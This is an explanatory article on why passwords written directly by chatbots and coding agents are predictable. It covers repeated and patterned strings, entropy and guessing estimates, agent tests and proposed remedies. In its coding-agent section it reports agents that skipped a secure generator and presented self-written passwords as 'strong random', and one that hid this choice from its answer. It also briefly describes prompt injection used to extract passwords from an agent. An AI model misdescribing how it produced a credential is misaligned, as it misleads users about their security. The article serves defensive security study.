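| Length in characters | 14 to 16, mostly 16 | 16 to 24, mostly 20 | 14 to 18, mostly 16 |
| Characters in all 50 passwords | `L` `9` `m` `2` `$` `#` | `7` `2` `!` `@` `#` | `9` `2` `!` |
| Passwords with an asterisk | 0 | 0 | 43 |

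Manthorpe reported that ChatGPT and Gemini were "slightly less regular" than Claude but still produced repeated passwords. This description understates the difference in duplicates and does not fit the published Gemini list. Sky News had a different batch of Claude passwords, so it may have had different ChatGPT and Gemini batches too.

The three models' passwords share some patterns. All 150 contain a 2, although only about a fifth of random 16-character passwords would, and none contains a 0. Of the 2,554 characters in the lists, about 365 would be vowels if each were drawn with equal probability from a set of 70, but only one is, a `u` in a Gemini password.

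Like Claude, the models avoid repeated characters. Gizmodo wrote that none of the passwords had repeats, but there is one exception, Gemini's `k9#vL2!mP9R&zQ5*`, which has two 9s. The pattern is most striking in GPT-5.2 because its passwords are longer. Only about one in 20 random 20-character passwords has no repeated character, but none of GPT-5.2's 50 passwords repeats a character.

### GPT-5.2

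Irregular's list has only the first password from each GPT-5.2 answer, 50 of the 135. This keeps the comparison with the other models fair, because a model can make its second suggestion different from its first. But the list doesn't show how often the other 85 passwords matched each other, which matters to anyone who picks the second suggestion.

Of the 50 listed passwords, 44 begin with v, five with m and one with a capital V. Q is the second character in 25 of the 44, or 57%, although Irregular wrote "almost half" and ITPro quoted the phrase. Gizmodo wrote that nearly half of all 50 passwords had Q as the second character, but the count is 26, slightly more than half.

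The passwords also have a regular structure. The third character is 7 in 46 of them, and the fourth is an exclamation mark in 49. In 47, the first eight characters form two groups of four, each with one uppercase and one lowercase letter, in either order, followed by a digit and a symbol. A generator choosing uniformly at random from 70 characters, including eight symbols, would produce such an opening about once in 49,000 passwords.

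Eighteen of GPT-5.2's passwords start with `vQ7!mZ2#`, and Claude's preferred string also appears 18 times. After writing `G7$kL9#m`, Claude added a Q in 21 of 26 cases and usually completed the preferred string. But GPT-5.2 followed `vQ7!mZ2#` with L and T five times each and with p and t four times each. It kept varying the characters after that, and all 18 passwords are different.

Their greater length explains little of this. If every GPT-5.2 password stopped after 16 characters, the list would still have 46 distinct passwords.

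The pattern also depends on the test conditions. In GitGuardian's larger test that spring, `vQ7!mZ` appeared in 6% of GPT-5.2's passwords, compared with 42% on Irregular's list.

### Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro

Irregular wrote that almost half of Gemini 3 Flash's passwords start with "K or k", but 41 of the 50 do, so Gizmodo's "most" is more accurate. "Almost half" is roughly true of each letter separately.

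When one of Gemini's passwords starts with a K, the next characters depend largely on whether the K is a capital. Of the 20 passwords that start with a capital K, 15 have # as the next character. Of the 21 that start with a small k, 15 continue with P, 9, a symbol and v, in that order. Gemini was the only one of the three models to begin any passwords with a digit, which it did six times. All 50 of its passwords contain a K, a P and a V, each in upper or lower case, including the nine that don't start with a K.

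Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model, added a security warning to its answer that advised against using the password because it had been "processed through servers". Irregular objected that this misrepresents the risk, which is mainly that the password is predictable.

The model's reason has some basis, and GitGuardian makes the same point about passwords from AI agents, which pass through a network, become known to the provider and may end up in a log file. But the objection also applies to a perfectly random password sent through a chat. Users who trust Google with their data could reasonably dismiss the warning and keep a password that an outsider might guess without access to any server. Gemini 3 Flash gave no warning in these tests, so Gizmodo was too general in attributing one to "Gemini".

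The image generator Nano Banana Pro behaved differently depending on the request. Irregular first asked for a picture of a sticky note on a monitor "with a secure password written on it", and the generator strongly favored what Irregular calls the "easy" password from a well-known *xkcd* comic about password strength. Irregular suggests that the model associates passwords on monitors with poor security, so this is presumably `Tr0ub4dor&3`, which the comic presents as easy to guess. A famous password is worse than a patterned string because the lists attackers ordinarily try are likely to include it.

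The Gemini pattern appeared when Irregular asked for a random password instead. The web interface was running Gemini 3 in its "Thinking" mode, so the language model may have chosen the password before the image generator drew it.

### Why a batch without duplicates can be predictable

Many of the passwords from GPT-5.2 and Gemini are near-duplicates:

| Model | First password | Second password | Difference |
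|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | `vG7!pQ2#Lm9@tR4$` | `vK7!pQ2#Lm9@tR4$` | second character |
| Gemini 3 Flash | `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR5$` | `kP9#vL2!mX7*qR4$` | 5 or 4 near the end |
| Gemini 3 Flash | `kP9#vR2!mZ6*qT4$` | `kP9#vR2!mZ6*qT4` | final `$` |
| Gemini 3 Flash | `kP9!vR#2mZ*7qL1x` | `kP9!vR#2mZ*7qL` | final `1x` |

GPT-5.2 gave the password `vK7!pQ2#Lm9@tR4$` twice. In a batch of 50 random 16-character passwords, the chance that any two would differ by at most one character is about one in 2.5 × 10²³.

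Near-duplicates help an attacker almost as much as duplicates do. An attacker who had 49 of the 50 passwords from one of these lists could try each of them, along with every version that has one character changed, added or removed, in fewer than 150,000 guesses. This would find the missing password in four of 50 cases for Gemini and three of 50 for GPT-5.2. The method is crude and ignores most of the patterns.

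Counting duplicates can fail to reveal even an extremely weak password generator. For example, a generator that always writes the same twelve characters and then picks four more uniformly at random from a set of 70 has only 24 million possible passwords. The graphics card in Kaspersky's 2024 study could test them all against an MD5 hash in well under a thousandth of a second. Yet only about one in 20,000 batches of 50 passwords from this generator would contain a duplicate.

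Fifty passwords are also too few to rule out that a model draws from a very small set. A source with just 1,000 equally likely passwords would still produce 50 different ones about 29% of the time. The lack of duplicates from Gemini therefore shows that it has no favorite as dominant as Claude's, but is weak evidence about how many passwords it can produce. The shared openings are more informative, since four of Gemini's passwords begin with `kP9#vR2!`. With a fair generator, even two passwords in a batch of 50 would share their first eight characters only about once in 470 billion batches.

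### The missing asterisk

Irregular noticed that Claude never used an asterisk and suggested that Markdown might be the reason. Chatbots often use Markdown to format text with ordinary characters. Putting an asterisk on each side of a word italicizes it, so an asterisk inside a password could in principle disappear from the screen.

GPT-5.2 also avoided the asterisk, which appears nowhere in the 992 characters of its listed passwords. But Gemini 3 Flash used one in 43 of its 50 passwords, so writing in Markdown is not enough to make a model avoid asterisks, unless Gemini uses Markdown much less than Claude does.

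Formatting habits probably do not explain why the models treated the asterisk differently. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked twelve models for essays on everyday topics and counted headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists. Claude Opus 4.6 used 0.96 of these features per 1,000 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.85 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.06. GPT-5.4 used none. Claude and Gemini models therefore formatted their essays at similar rates, even though they treated the asterisk in opposite ways in the password tests. The comparison is indirect because the essays came from different versions of Gemini and GPT, and a request for a password may call for different formatting.

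Claude's other omissions further weaken the Markdown explanation for the missing asterisk. Its list also lacks 30 of the 52 uppercase and lowercase letters, as well as % and ^, which have no function in standard Markdown. With so many characters missing, the asterisk's absence needs no special explanation. Claude also used # in every password, although Markdown uses it to mark headings. A # in the middle of a line doesn't affect formatting, but neither does a single asterisk, and none of Gemini's passwords has more than one.

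A model might still learn to avoid asterisks from examples in which they caused problems. One could test this directly by asking Claude for passwords in a format without Markdown, such as a plain data file, and counting the asterisks. Irregular suggested the idea only as a possibility and did not report such a test.

### How further training narrows a model's choices

The three companies have not explained the patterns. Google and Anthropic declined to comment to Sky News, according to Manthorpe, and none of the three had responded to Gizmodo when it published. Research on simpler random choices offers a partial explanation. West and Potts found that base versions of Llama spread their choices more evenly than instruction-trained versions, and the same is true of other models.

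The most precise measurements come from October, when Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared 15 pairs of openly available models, each with a base version and an instruction-trained version. Earlier studies had asked for a random number many times and counted the answers. Ansari instead read the probabilities directly from the models, so the results have no sampling error. Each number's probability was summed over the different ways of writing it and included the probability that the answer would stop there.

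Ansari measured unevenness as the distance from a uniform distribution:

TV = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

Here P(n) is the probability of the number n, and N is how many numbers the model can choose from. The distance is 0 if every number is equally likely. For numbers from 1 to 30, it reaches its maximum of about 0.967 when the model always gives the same one. All 15 pairs became less even with instruction training, though by very different amounts:

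| Model | Distance, base version | Distance, instruction-trained | Favorite, base version | Favorite, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (Alibaba) | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B (Ai2) | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B (Hugging Face) | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

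The models did not share a most common number after training. Qwen3 1.7B's base version produced 17 about 18% of the time, while the instruction-trained version produced 15 in 99.3% of cases and almost never 17. The password lists look similar, with each model tending to start passwords in its own way.

Ansari also checked whether the software that picks from the models' probabilities could be causing the unevenness. Removing the least likely candidates, a common setting, typically moved the distribution by only 0.035. Most of the unevenness was already in the probabilities.

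Some of the number habits do not fully carry over to passwords. The instruction-trained models almost never chose the lowest or highest number in a range, and they avoided multiples of 10. Yet every Claude and Gemini password contains a 9, the highest digit, although the lack of zeros in the 150 passwords might fit the pattern.

Jang and colleagues traced the narrowing in OLMo 2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They asked each version to make random choices with stated probabilities and measured how far the results were from those probabilities. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after training that rewards answers a computer can check.

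More training of any kind might have had this effect, so they also tested a version of Qwen2.5 that had received trillions of additional tokens but no instruction training. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-trained version's was 0.540. In another experiment, they exaggerated the changes that the first stage of instruction training had made to OLMo 2, which made its choices even more uneven. These results are good evidence that instruction training causes much of the narrowing, at least in these models. The base models were not good at the task either, and all three that the team compared with instruction-trained versions failed both tests with five unequal options.

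One possible cause is the preferences of the people who rate answers during training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that raters tend to prefer answers the base model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Rewarding those preferences would make typical answers more common. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites research that found the steepest loss of variety in the training stage that uses better and worse answers. In OLMo 2, that stage also reduced variety the most, but only slightly more than the stage that uses example answers (0.090 compared with 0.085).

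Human ideas of what looks random may influence which choices models favor. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* says that people see prime numbers as more random because they resist simple categories, and that the models' favorites were all prime. However, its list of favorites includes 4, which is not prime. The prime number 7 is common in the passwords, but 9 is also common and is not prime.

Larger models are not necessarily better at choosing randomly. When West and Potts asked Llama models for single random numbers, the 70-billion-parameter versions gave answers that were further from uniform than those of the 8-billion-parameter versions, both before and after instruction training.

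There is also evidence that the narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models give answers that are too varied, depending on the data, and that training on examples can move the variety toward the desired level whether it starts too low or too high. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for random four-digit PINs, and most came close to an even spread over the 10,000 possibilities. Many of them were much less even with whole numbers from −10 to 10, favoring 3, 7 and their negatives. Kimi K2.5 spread its whole numbers fairly evenly when asked in English but always gave the same one when asked in Chinese.

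The PIN result suggests that having many options can help, but the chatbots still produced duplicate and patterned passwords, even though a password has vastly more possible values than a PIN. None of these experiments covered Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash at successive stages of training.

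## How many guesses the passwords would take

Password strength meters give Claude's passwords excellent ratings. When Irregular tested its first password from Claude Opus 4.6, the meter in KeePass, a free password manager, estimated about 100 bits of entropy, and another meter, zxcvbn, put the cracking time at "centuries". Sky News ran a Claude password through an online checker, which estimated 129 million trillion years. Irregular's own estimates were 27 bits for Claude and 20 bits for GPT-5.2, low enough that a fast graphics card could guess the passwords in under a thousandth of a second.

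Cracking times in years depend heavily on the guessing speed the checker assumes. Even if a password can contain any of the 94 keyboard characters, the graphics card in Kaspersky's 2024 study could try every 16-character combination against an MD5 hash in about 7 trillion years. The checker Sky News used must have assumed a much slower attack.

### Why the meters are wrong

A strength meter scores each password on its own. The simplest method treats every character as a random draw from the 94 on a keyboard. For `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, that gives 16 characters at 6.55 bits each, or about 105 bits.

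Wheeler (2012), in *zxcvbn*, explains that this sum is accurate for random strings but overestimates the strength of the patterns people usually choose. Wheeler wrote zxcvbn at Dropbox to catch those patterns. It searches a password for words, names, common passwords, dates, sequences and keyboard runs such as "qwerty", and scores each pattern by how many guesses an attacker who knew the pattern would need. For example, `rrrrr` gets about 7 bits, because there are 26 × 5 = 130 ways to repeat a lowercase letter up to five times. It treats characters that fit no pattern as random.

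The string Claude produced most often has no ordinary words, dates or keyboard runs, so zxcvbn treats it as essentially random. KeePass also searches for the combination of patterns and single characters that would make a password easiest to guess. Its older versions deducted points for repeated characters, which Claude's passwords never have.

No strength meter of this kind can detect that Claude gave the same password 18 times in 50. The password manager company 1Password explains that a meter needs information about how a password was generated to be accurate. Its own meter has that information for passwords 1Password has just created, but not for ones a user types in. In 2016, a contributor to a KeePass forum on SourceForge made the same point to a user who wondered why passwords generated with identical settings got different scores. The passwords were equally strong, and the scores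 differed only because of errors in the estimates.

A website could partly fix this by adding known strings to zxcvbn's dictionary, using a feature meant for things like the user's name and email address. Adding `G7$kL9#m` would lower the scores of the 26 passwords on Irregular's list that begin with it, but not those of the other 24.

### Claude's 27 bits

Irregular estimated the strength of Claude's passwords by counting how often each character appeared at each position. The shares for the first character range from 52% for G to 4% each for x, T, j and K, so Shannon's formula gives

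H = −0.52 log₂(0.52) − 0.18 log₂(0.18) − 0.14 log₂(0.14) − 4 × 0.04 log₂(0.04)

≈ 0.49 + 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.74 = 2.08 bits

A character chosen uniformly at random from a set of 70 has 6.13 bits of entropy. In these passwords, the second character has only 0.48 bits because it is almost always a 7, and the thirteenth has the most, at 2.85. The sixteen positions add up to 27.4 bits, close to Irregular's figure of 27, compared with 98 bits for a random 16-character password.

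About one pair of passwords in eight on Irregular's list matches, so 27 bits cannot mean that there were 2²⁷ (about 134 million) equally likely passwords. If there were, two requests would produce the same password only once in about 134 million pairs.

The main flaw is that adding up the positions treats them as independent. If they were, the probability of the preferred string would be the product of its characters' separate frequencies, or about 1 in 1,900 requests. The string appeared far more often because Claude's choices depend on each other. For example, the same seven characters always followed an initial G.

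The correct sum uses the entropy of each character given all the characters before it:

H(X₁, …, X₁₆) = H(X₁) + H(X₂ | X₁) + … + H(X₁₆ | X₁, …, X₁₅)

Knowing the earlier characters can only reduce the average uncertainty about the next one, so in principle, adding up the uncertainty at each position separately never underestimates the total. Irregular mentions probabilities conditioned on earlier characters in its explanation, but the match with 27.4 indicates that it used the simple sum.

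The error is large even for the first eight characters. Their separate entropies add up to 10.4 bits, but the 50 passwords have only 13 different eight-character openings, and the entropy of the whole opening is 2.6 bits. Replacing 10.4 with 2.6 and leaving the other eight positions unchanged would reduce the total from 27.4 bits to 19.6. The true figure is probably even lower, because the later characters also depend on each other.

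Fifty passwords are too few to estimate entropy from the frequencies of whole passwords instead of position by position, because the result can never exceed log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 bits. Claude's list gives about 4.0 bits. Gemini 3 Flash, which gave 50 different passwords, would score the maximum, and so would a perfect generator with 98 bits.

Small samples also affect the counts by position, because rare characters may not appear at all, but the effect there is much smaller. A standard correction would add only about 1.5 bits to the 27.4. Irregular's list therefore shows only that the entropy of Claude's passwords is between about 4 and 20 bits.

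### GPT-5.2's 20 bits

Irregular could read some of GPT-5.2's probabilities directly, because OpenAI's API can return the five most likely tokens at each step, along with their log probabilities. Irregular did this for a single response, whose first password was `V7m#Qp4!zL9@tR2^xN6$`.

The most likely first character was a lowercase v, at 46.3%. Irregular counted all characters outside the five most likely as a single sixth option and calculated an entropy of 2.19 bits for the first character. This was the highest in the password, and most of the other characters had less than 1 bit. The total for all 20 characters was about 20 bits, equivalent to roughly a million equally likely passwords, compared with 123 bits for a random password of that length.

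This method is better than counting by position in one respect, because the model computes each probability from the characters already written. But a generator's entropy is an average over all the passwords it might produce, and Irregular used only one. That password was also unusual because it began with a capital V, as only one of the 50 GPT-5.2 passwords on the published list does.

The single response also seems to come from different conditions than the list. Of the 50 listed passwords, 44 (88%) begin with a lowercase v. If v had a 46.3% chance of coming first each time, 44 or more passwords would begin with it in about one in a billion batches of 50. The first characters on the list have an entropy of 0.61 bits, less than a third of the figure for the single response. A lower temperature for the list could explain some of the difference, but Irregular did not give the temperature for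 the single response. If the later characters on the list are similarly less varied, 20 bits is too high an estimate for those passwords.

Treating all the less likely characters as one lowers the entropy estimate. The last probability in Irregular's calculation for the first character is 18.7%, which appears to be the combined share of all characters outside the top five. If 65 other characters shared it equally, the first character's entropy would be about 1.1 bits higher. The correction should be smaller for most later characters, whose probabilities are more concentrated.

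Irregular also made a small arithmetic or typing error. It wrote that the fifteenth character, a 2, had a probability of 99.7% and an entropy of 0.004 bits. With a single alternative at 0.3%, the formula gives

−0.997 log₂(0.997) − 0.003 log₂(0.003) ≈ 0.004 + 0.025 ≈ 0.03 bits

Irregular may have left out the second term, or the probability may have been 99.97%, for which the full formula gives 0.004. Either way, the difference is less than 0.03 bits, which hardly affects the total. Irregular used all the terms for the first character, so it probably did not make the same omission throughout.

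Some news reports merged the two estimates. TechRadar and Slashdot's *LLM-Generated Passwords Look Strong but Crack in Hours, Researchers Find* (2026) gave 20 to 27 bits for 16-character AI passwords and 98 to 120 bits for random ones. A random 16-character password has 98 bits if it is drawn from a set of 70 characters. The 20 and the 120 both come from the estimate for GPT-5.2's 20-character password. The ends of the 20-to-27 range come from different models, password lengths and methods, so the range is not a margin of error. ITPro kept the figures for Claude separate, comparing 27 bits with 98.

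### What an average hides

Even an attacker who knew the passwords' exact entropy could not calculate from it how many guesses to expect. *Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy* (2012) cites information theorist James Massey's proof that entropy sets a lower limit on the average number of guesses but no general upper limit.

*Guesswork, large deviations and Shannon entropy* notes that this result raised serious doubts about using entropy to measure how hard a password is to guess.

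An example in *Naturally Rehearsing Passwords* (2013) shows that entropy alone doesn't determine how many guesses an attacker needs. Suppose one generator draws evenly from 2²⁷ passwords. Another gives the same fixed password half the time and otherwise draws evenly from 2⁵² others. Both have exactly 27 bits of entropy. An attacker's first guess almost never works against the first generator, but guessing the fixed password works half the time against the second. If that guess fails, the attacker needs about 2 quadrillion more on average.

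Claude is more like the second generator. The standard measure for an attacker who makes only one guess is min-entropy, which depends only on the probability p₁ of the most common password:

H∞ = −log₂ p₁

For the preferred string, with p₁ = 0.36, this gives about 1.5 bits. The 95% confidence interval for its frequency, 24% to 50%, corresponds to 2.1 to 1.0 bits. At Claude's default temperature of 1.0, the string's estimated share of 19% would give 2.4 bits.

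By this measure, people choose better passwords than Claude. In *The science of guessing*, Bonneau analyzed the disguised passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users. The most common one accounted for 1.08% of users, a min-entropy of 6.5 bits. Claude's top password in Irregular's test was 33 times as common as that. The comparison holds only if the victim's request to Claude was much like Irregular's, but trying that password takes an attacker only one guess.

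Based on Irregular's list, the chance that two users get the same password is about 13%, the same as if Claude chose evenly from eight passwords. That corresponds to 3 bits.

Many of Claude's other passwords are much less common. About half of new requests would probably produce a password that isn't on the list, so an attacker who tried all 30 listed passwords would succeed about half the time. Bonneau converts such results into bits by finding how many equally likely passwords would give the attacker the same success rate for the same number of guesses. Here that number is about 63, or 6 bits. For the Yahoo users, Bonneau estimated about 20 bits against the best possible offline attack.

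The estimate for new passwords is rough, and the list may be less useful to an attacker than the estimate suggests. Only seven of the last 25 passwords in the published order match any of the first 25, and all seven are the preferred string. The passwords that appeared once or twice in the first 25 would not have helped an attacker guess any of the last 25.

With a longer list, an attacker would guess more of the rare passwords, but perhaps slowly. Even in Bonneau's collection of 70 million Yahoo passwords, 42.5% appeared only once. To guess Claude's rarer passwords efficiently, the attacker would need a statistical model that generates new strings with the same patterns, an approach GitGuardian later described.

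One Slashdot commenter argued that passwords with 27 bits of entropy were probably better than those people choose themselves. That may be true of Claude's rarest passwords, but it isn't true of the whole batch, because a single guess would succeed so often.

### Seconds or hours

Irregular wrote that a standard computer could crack a 27-bit password in "seconds". TechRadar and Slashdot both wrote that it would take "hours", even on old hardware, but that estimate does not appear in Irregular's post. Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav told Sky News that old computers could crack the passwords "in a relatively short amount of time".

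Both figures are possible, depending on how the website hashes its passwords. In a footnote, Irregular explains that it assumed a simple hash function and no limit on attempts, and that it disregarded slow hashes. Wheeler made more cautious assumptions for zxcvbn, with a slow hash that takes 10 milliseconds per guess and an attacker who uses 100 processor cores. The average times, if all the possible passwords were equally likely, would be:

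| Attack | 20 bits | 27 bits | 98 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5, graphics card from Kaspersky's 2024 study | 3 microseconds | 0.4 milliseconds | 32 billion years |
| Slow hash, 100 cores | 52 seconds | 1.9 hours | 530 quadrillion years |
| Slow hash, one core | 1.5 hours | 7.8 days | 53 quintillion years |

Old hardware could also account for the "hours". A computer that makes 37,000 guesses a second would need an hour to try all 2²⁷ possibilities.

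Irregular calculated these times from its entropy estimates and did not report cracking any passwords. The estimates assume an attacker who can try Claude's or GPT-5.2's likely passwords before other strings, and Irregular wrote only that such attacks may become possible "if tools are developed". Another Slashdot commenter doubted that the researchers could crack a real 16-character password. The commenter is right if the attacker tries every combination in order, because Claude's passwords are then as safe as random ones of the same length. They lose that protection if the attacker tries the model's usual output first.

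The times in the table also do not apply to a login page, where NIST limits consecutive failures to 100. Within that limit, an attacker would have about a one in 1.3 million chance of guessing a password chosen from 2²⁷ equally likely ones. The first guess at a password from Irregular's Claude test would succeed 36% of the time.

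## Coding agents and the dispute over the remedy

A coding agent can avoid weak passwords by running a single command. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can use the command line on the user's computer, where `openssl rand -base64 12` prints a 16-character string using the secure random generator in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption toolkit. The string has 96 bits of entropy, close to the 98 bits of a random 16-character password drawn from 70 possible characters. But when Irregular asked several agents for passwords, some skipped the command and made up passwords themselves, as a chatbot would.

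### How the agents answered

Irregular tried Claude Code, Codex, Gemini-CLI, Cursor and Antigravity, but did not give separate results for Cursor or Antigravity. It described the others like this:

| Agent and model | Asked to "generate" a password | Asked to "suggest" a password |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | Usually wrote it directly, sometimes ran `openssl rand` | Not reported |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Usually ran `openssl rand` or similar | Wrote it directly |
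| Gemini-CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | Usually ran `openssl rand` | Wrote it directly |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | Sometimes used a secure generator, several times wrote it directly | Not reported |

Claude Code's usual method improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but changing the verb in the request to "suggest" undid the improvement. "Suggest" may sound more like a request for an idea than for a finished password, but few users would expect the choice of verb to affect their security.

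The agents' written reasoning shows that they sometimes considered using a tool and decided against it. Opus 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the request was simple and needed no tools. It left this out of its answer, so a user who read only the answer could not tell how it had made the password. GPT-5.3-Codex, running at its highest reasoning setting, wrote a password itself and called it a "strong random password".

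In one run, an older model, GPT-5.2-Codex, planned to create the password "locally, without external tools" and to check with the user first. It then asked only about length and character types, not the method. In another run, the password in its reasoning differed from the one in its answer, so it apparently wrote a new one instead of copying the first.

Irregular's coding-agent examples are demonstrations, and it published no rates for them. "Usually" could mean six runs in ten or 99 in 100, and Irregular doesn't say how often it tried each request. The missing rates matter most for the change in wording from "generate" to "suggest". If an agent wrote one password in ten directly whatever the wording, a single test with "suggest" would have a 10% chance of producing a misleading example. Chance is a less likely explanation because Claude Code and Gemini-CLI both changed in the same direction,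 but only repeated runs with each wording could measure the effect.

### Passwords that developers did not request

Developers who ask an agent to set up a service may not realize that it needs a password. Irregular's example is MariaDB, an open-source database. Some agents often generated a password securely when asked to "set up a secure MariaDB server", but might write one themselves when asked to "set up a MariaDB server" and then to "configure a root user on the server". The second wording could therefore leave the root user, which has full control of the database, with a weak password.

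Irregular also published pieces of code in which agents had written passwords or keys. One is a MariaDB configuration file with the root password `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB`. This password contains the sequence `K9mP2v`, and two of the five Claude passwords in Manthorpe's article start with the same sequence if their symbols are removed. A random 16-character string of letters and digits would contain that sequence about once in 5 billion attempts. Irregular did not name the agent, but the match suggests that it was running a Claude model.

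Another example is a web service with the access key `sk-metrics-4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d`. Irregular pointed out that the last 24 characters alternate between digits and letters. Random hexadecimal characters (the ten digits and the letters a to f) would alternate this way, starting with a digit, about once in 36 million attempts. All ten digits also appear before any digit repeats, and each half of the 24-character string uses each of the six letters exactly once. Even among strings that alternate, random selection would produce both of these patterns about once in 12 million attempts.

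The third password, `P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024`, comes from a script for PostgreSQL, another database. It is just "Postgres", "Secure" and a year with some letters replaced by digits, a pattern that ordinary password-guessing programs handle well. Irregular wrote that a reviewer should catch it, but that there might not be a review.

The web service and the PostgreSQL script use these values only if the operator has not supplied others. That makes them less dangerous than a fixed password but easier to overlook, because the software works normally even if the operator forgets to replace them. A safer program would stop with an error if the password was missing. In a fourth example, a settings file for the Redis database, the agent added a comment telling the user to change the password before using the system in production. Claude gave a similar reminder in Trail of Bits' 2024 test.

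Agents that operate a web browser can also create passwords unnoticed. In a single demonstration, Irregular showed ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, registering a new user on the technology forum Hacker News with a password the model had written. A browser agent may not have access to a command line, in which case its developer would have to provide a password generator.

### What "unfixable" refers to

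Irregular concluded that passwords written directly by a language model are weak and that this is "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments". Gizmodo took this to mean that a simple update probably would not solve the problem. Several readers of Schneier's blog thought an update would work. Patrick Gill pointed out that language models had once been bad at arithmetic too, and asked how long before a good one used `/dev/urandom`, a source of secure random data built into Linux and macOS. Another commenter, Ron, expected the big AI companies to fix the problem almost immediately.

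But Irregular's "unfixable" applies only to passwords that come directly from the model. In the same post, Irregular recommends that AI companies train their models to use secure generators by default, and says AI could generate passwords correctly but often doesn't. Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav told Sky News that the companies should instruct their models to use a tool for random passwords, much as a person would use a calculator. Gill made almost the same comparison eight days later, apparently as an objection. Trail of Bits had asked for safer defaults a year and a half earlier.

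Research on other random choices mostly supports Irregular's view of direct output. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that models writing multiple-choice questions strongly favored certain answer positions, despite explicit instructions to distribute answers evenly. Raising the temperature also left Claude's password patterns largely intact.

As a partial exception, the most capable models can produce fairly good random numbers by working through the steps of a pseudorandom generator in their written reasoning, according to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026). A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so the model still has to choose a seed unpredictably. If it chose evenly among a thousand seeds, an attacker who knew the algorithm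 would need at most a thousand guesses, however long the password was. The model would probably choose less evenly, since language models pick some numbers, such as 42, more often than others.

Generating passwords with code can also produce duplicates. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* notes that programmers often fix the random seed so that they can repeat a result, and a password script with a fixed seed would produce the same password on every fresh run. The paper also objects that calling a generator adds substantial overhead for an agent that needs random numbers constantly, but this hardly applies to passwords, which an agent needs only occasionally.

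### Whether agents will use the right tool

The remaining disagreement is about how reliably agents will use a secure generator. In March, Chris Drake commented on Schneier's blog that language models always create perfect passwords because they use an appropriate tool. Irregular's examples contradict "always", and so does Drake's own evidence, because Drake's model had used both `openssl rand` and `rand()`, and in common languages such as C and PHP, `rand()` is not secure enough for passwords. Clive Robinson replied that a password is only as good as the tool that generates it.

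ChatGPT and Claude were already choosing the wrong tool in 2024, when they wrote password scripts with Python's `random` module. The module is unsafe for passwords because someone who sees enough of its output can predict the rest. Trail of Bits gave a different reason. It said the module takes its seed from the system clock, so an attacker could easily reproduce every password such a script might have made in the past year. On most computers, however, Python takes the seed from the operating system's secure random source, so this attack would fail. In Rob Russell's informal test in February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a script with the correct module, `secrets`, which is a good sign, though from only one script.

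The most specific remedy in the comments came from Matthias Urlichs, who suggested that AI companies replace the password-like strings in their training data with instructions to call a generator. Urlichs argued that models can already generate a password properly if asked, but do not apply that ability in the middle of another task, so they need both a tool and training to use it. The argument fits Irregular's observation that agents able to run `openssl rand` did not always do so.

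Irregular also suggested adding an instruction to AGENTS.md, a file of standing directions for coding agents, but wanted developers to rely mainly on technical controls that block or replace passwords written by the model. An instruction might make an agent use the generator more often, but the change from "generate" to "suggest" shows how easily wording can affect its choice.

A commenter called jm pointed out that an attacker may be able to extract even a perfectly generated password if it is in the text the model is processing. The attacker could do this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Keeping the password out of the text the model processes helps, but an attacker could still trick the agent into misusing its access.

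### How serious the problem is

Lahav told Sky News that anyone who had used an AI-generated password should change it immediately. Graeme Stewart, head of public sector at the security company Check Point, was calmer. He called the problem avoidable but "high-impact when it goes wrong", and said it was one of the rare security issues with a simple fix. The two views are compatible, since Stewart did not suggest keeping the passwords. Replacing a password takes a few minutes, so Lahav's advice makes sense even if attackers are not yet targeting such passwords.

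The fix is simple only for people who know they have such a password. Lahav warned that some people may be exposed without realizing it because they gave a complicated task to an AI. Schneier was not surprised that language models are bad at making passwords, but considered it a problem because autonomous agents will be creating accounts. He added that the process of authenticating such agents has "all sorts of deep problems", which better passwords would not solve.

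Robert Hann of Entrust, an identity security company, recommended passkeys instead of passwords. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device keeps the private key, often behind a face or fingerprint check, and the website stores only the public one. Neither a person nor a model has to invent a password, and an attacker who steals the public keys cannot use them to log in. But passkeys work only on sites that support them, and they do not replace the database password in a configuration file.

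Sky News recommended a long, memorable phrase for people who still need a password. A phrase that comes easily to mind may be predictable too, so letting a password manager choose the words is safer. Six words drawn at random from a list of 7,776 have about 78 bits of entropy. Kevin Curran, a cybersecurity professor at Ulster University, told ITPro that organizations should ban public chatbots for security-sensitive tasks, require approved password managers and train their staff.

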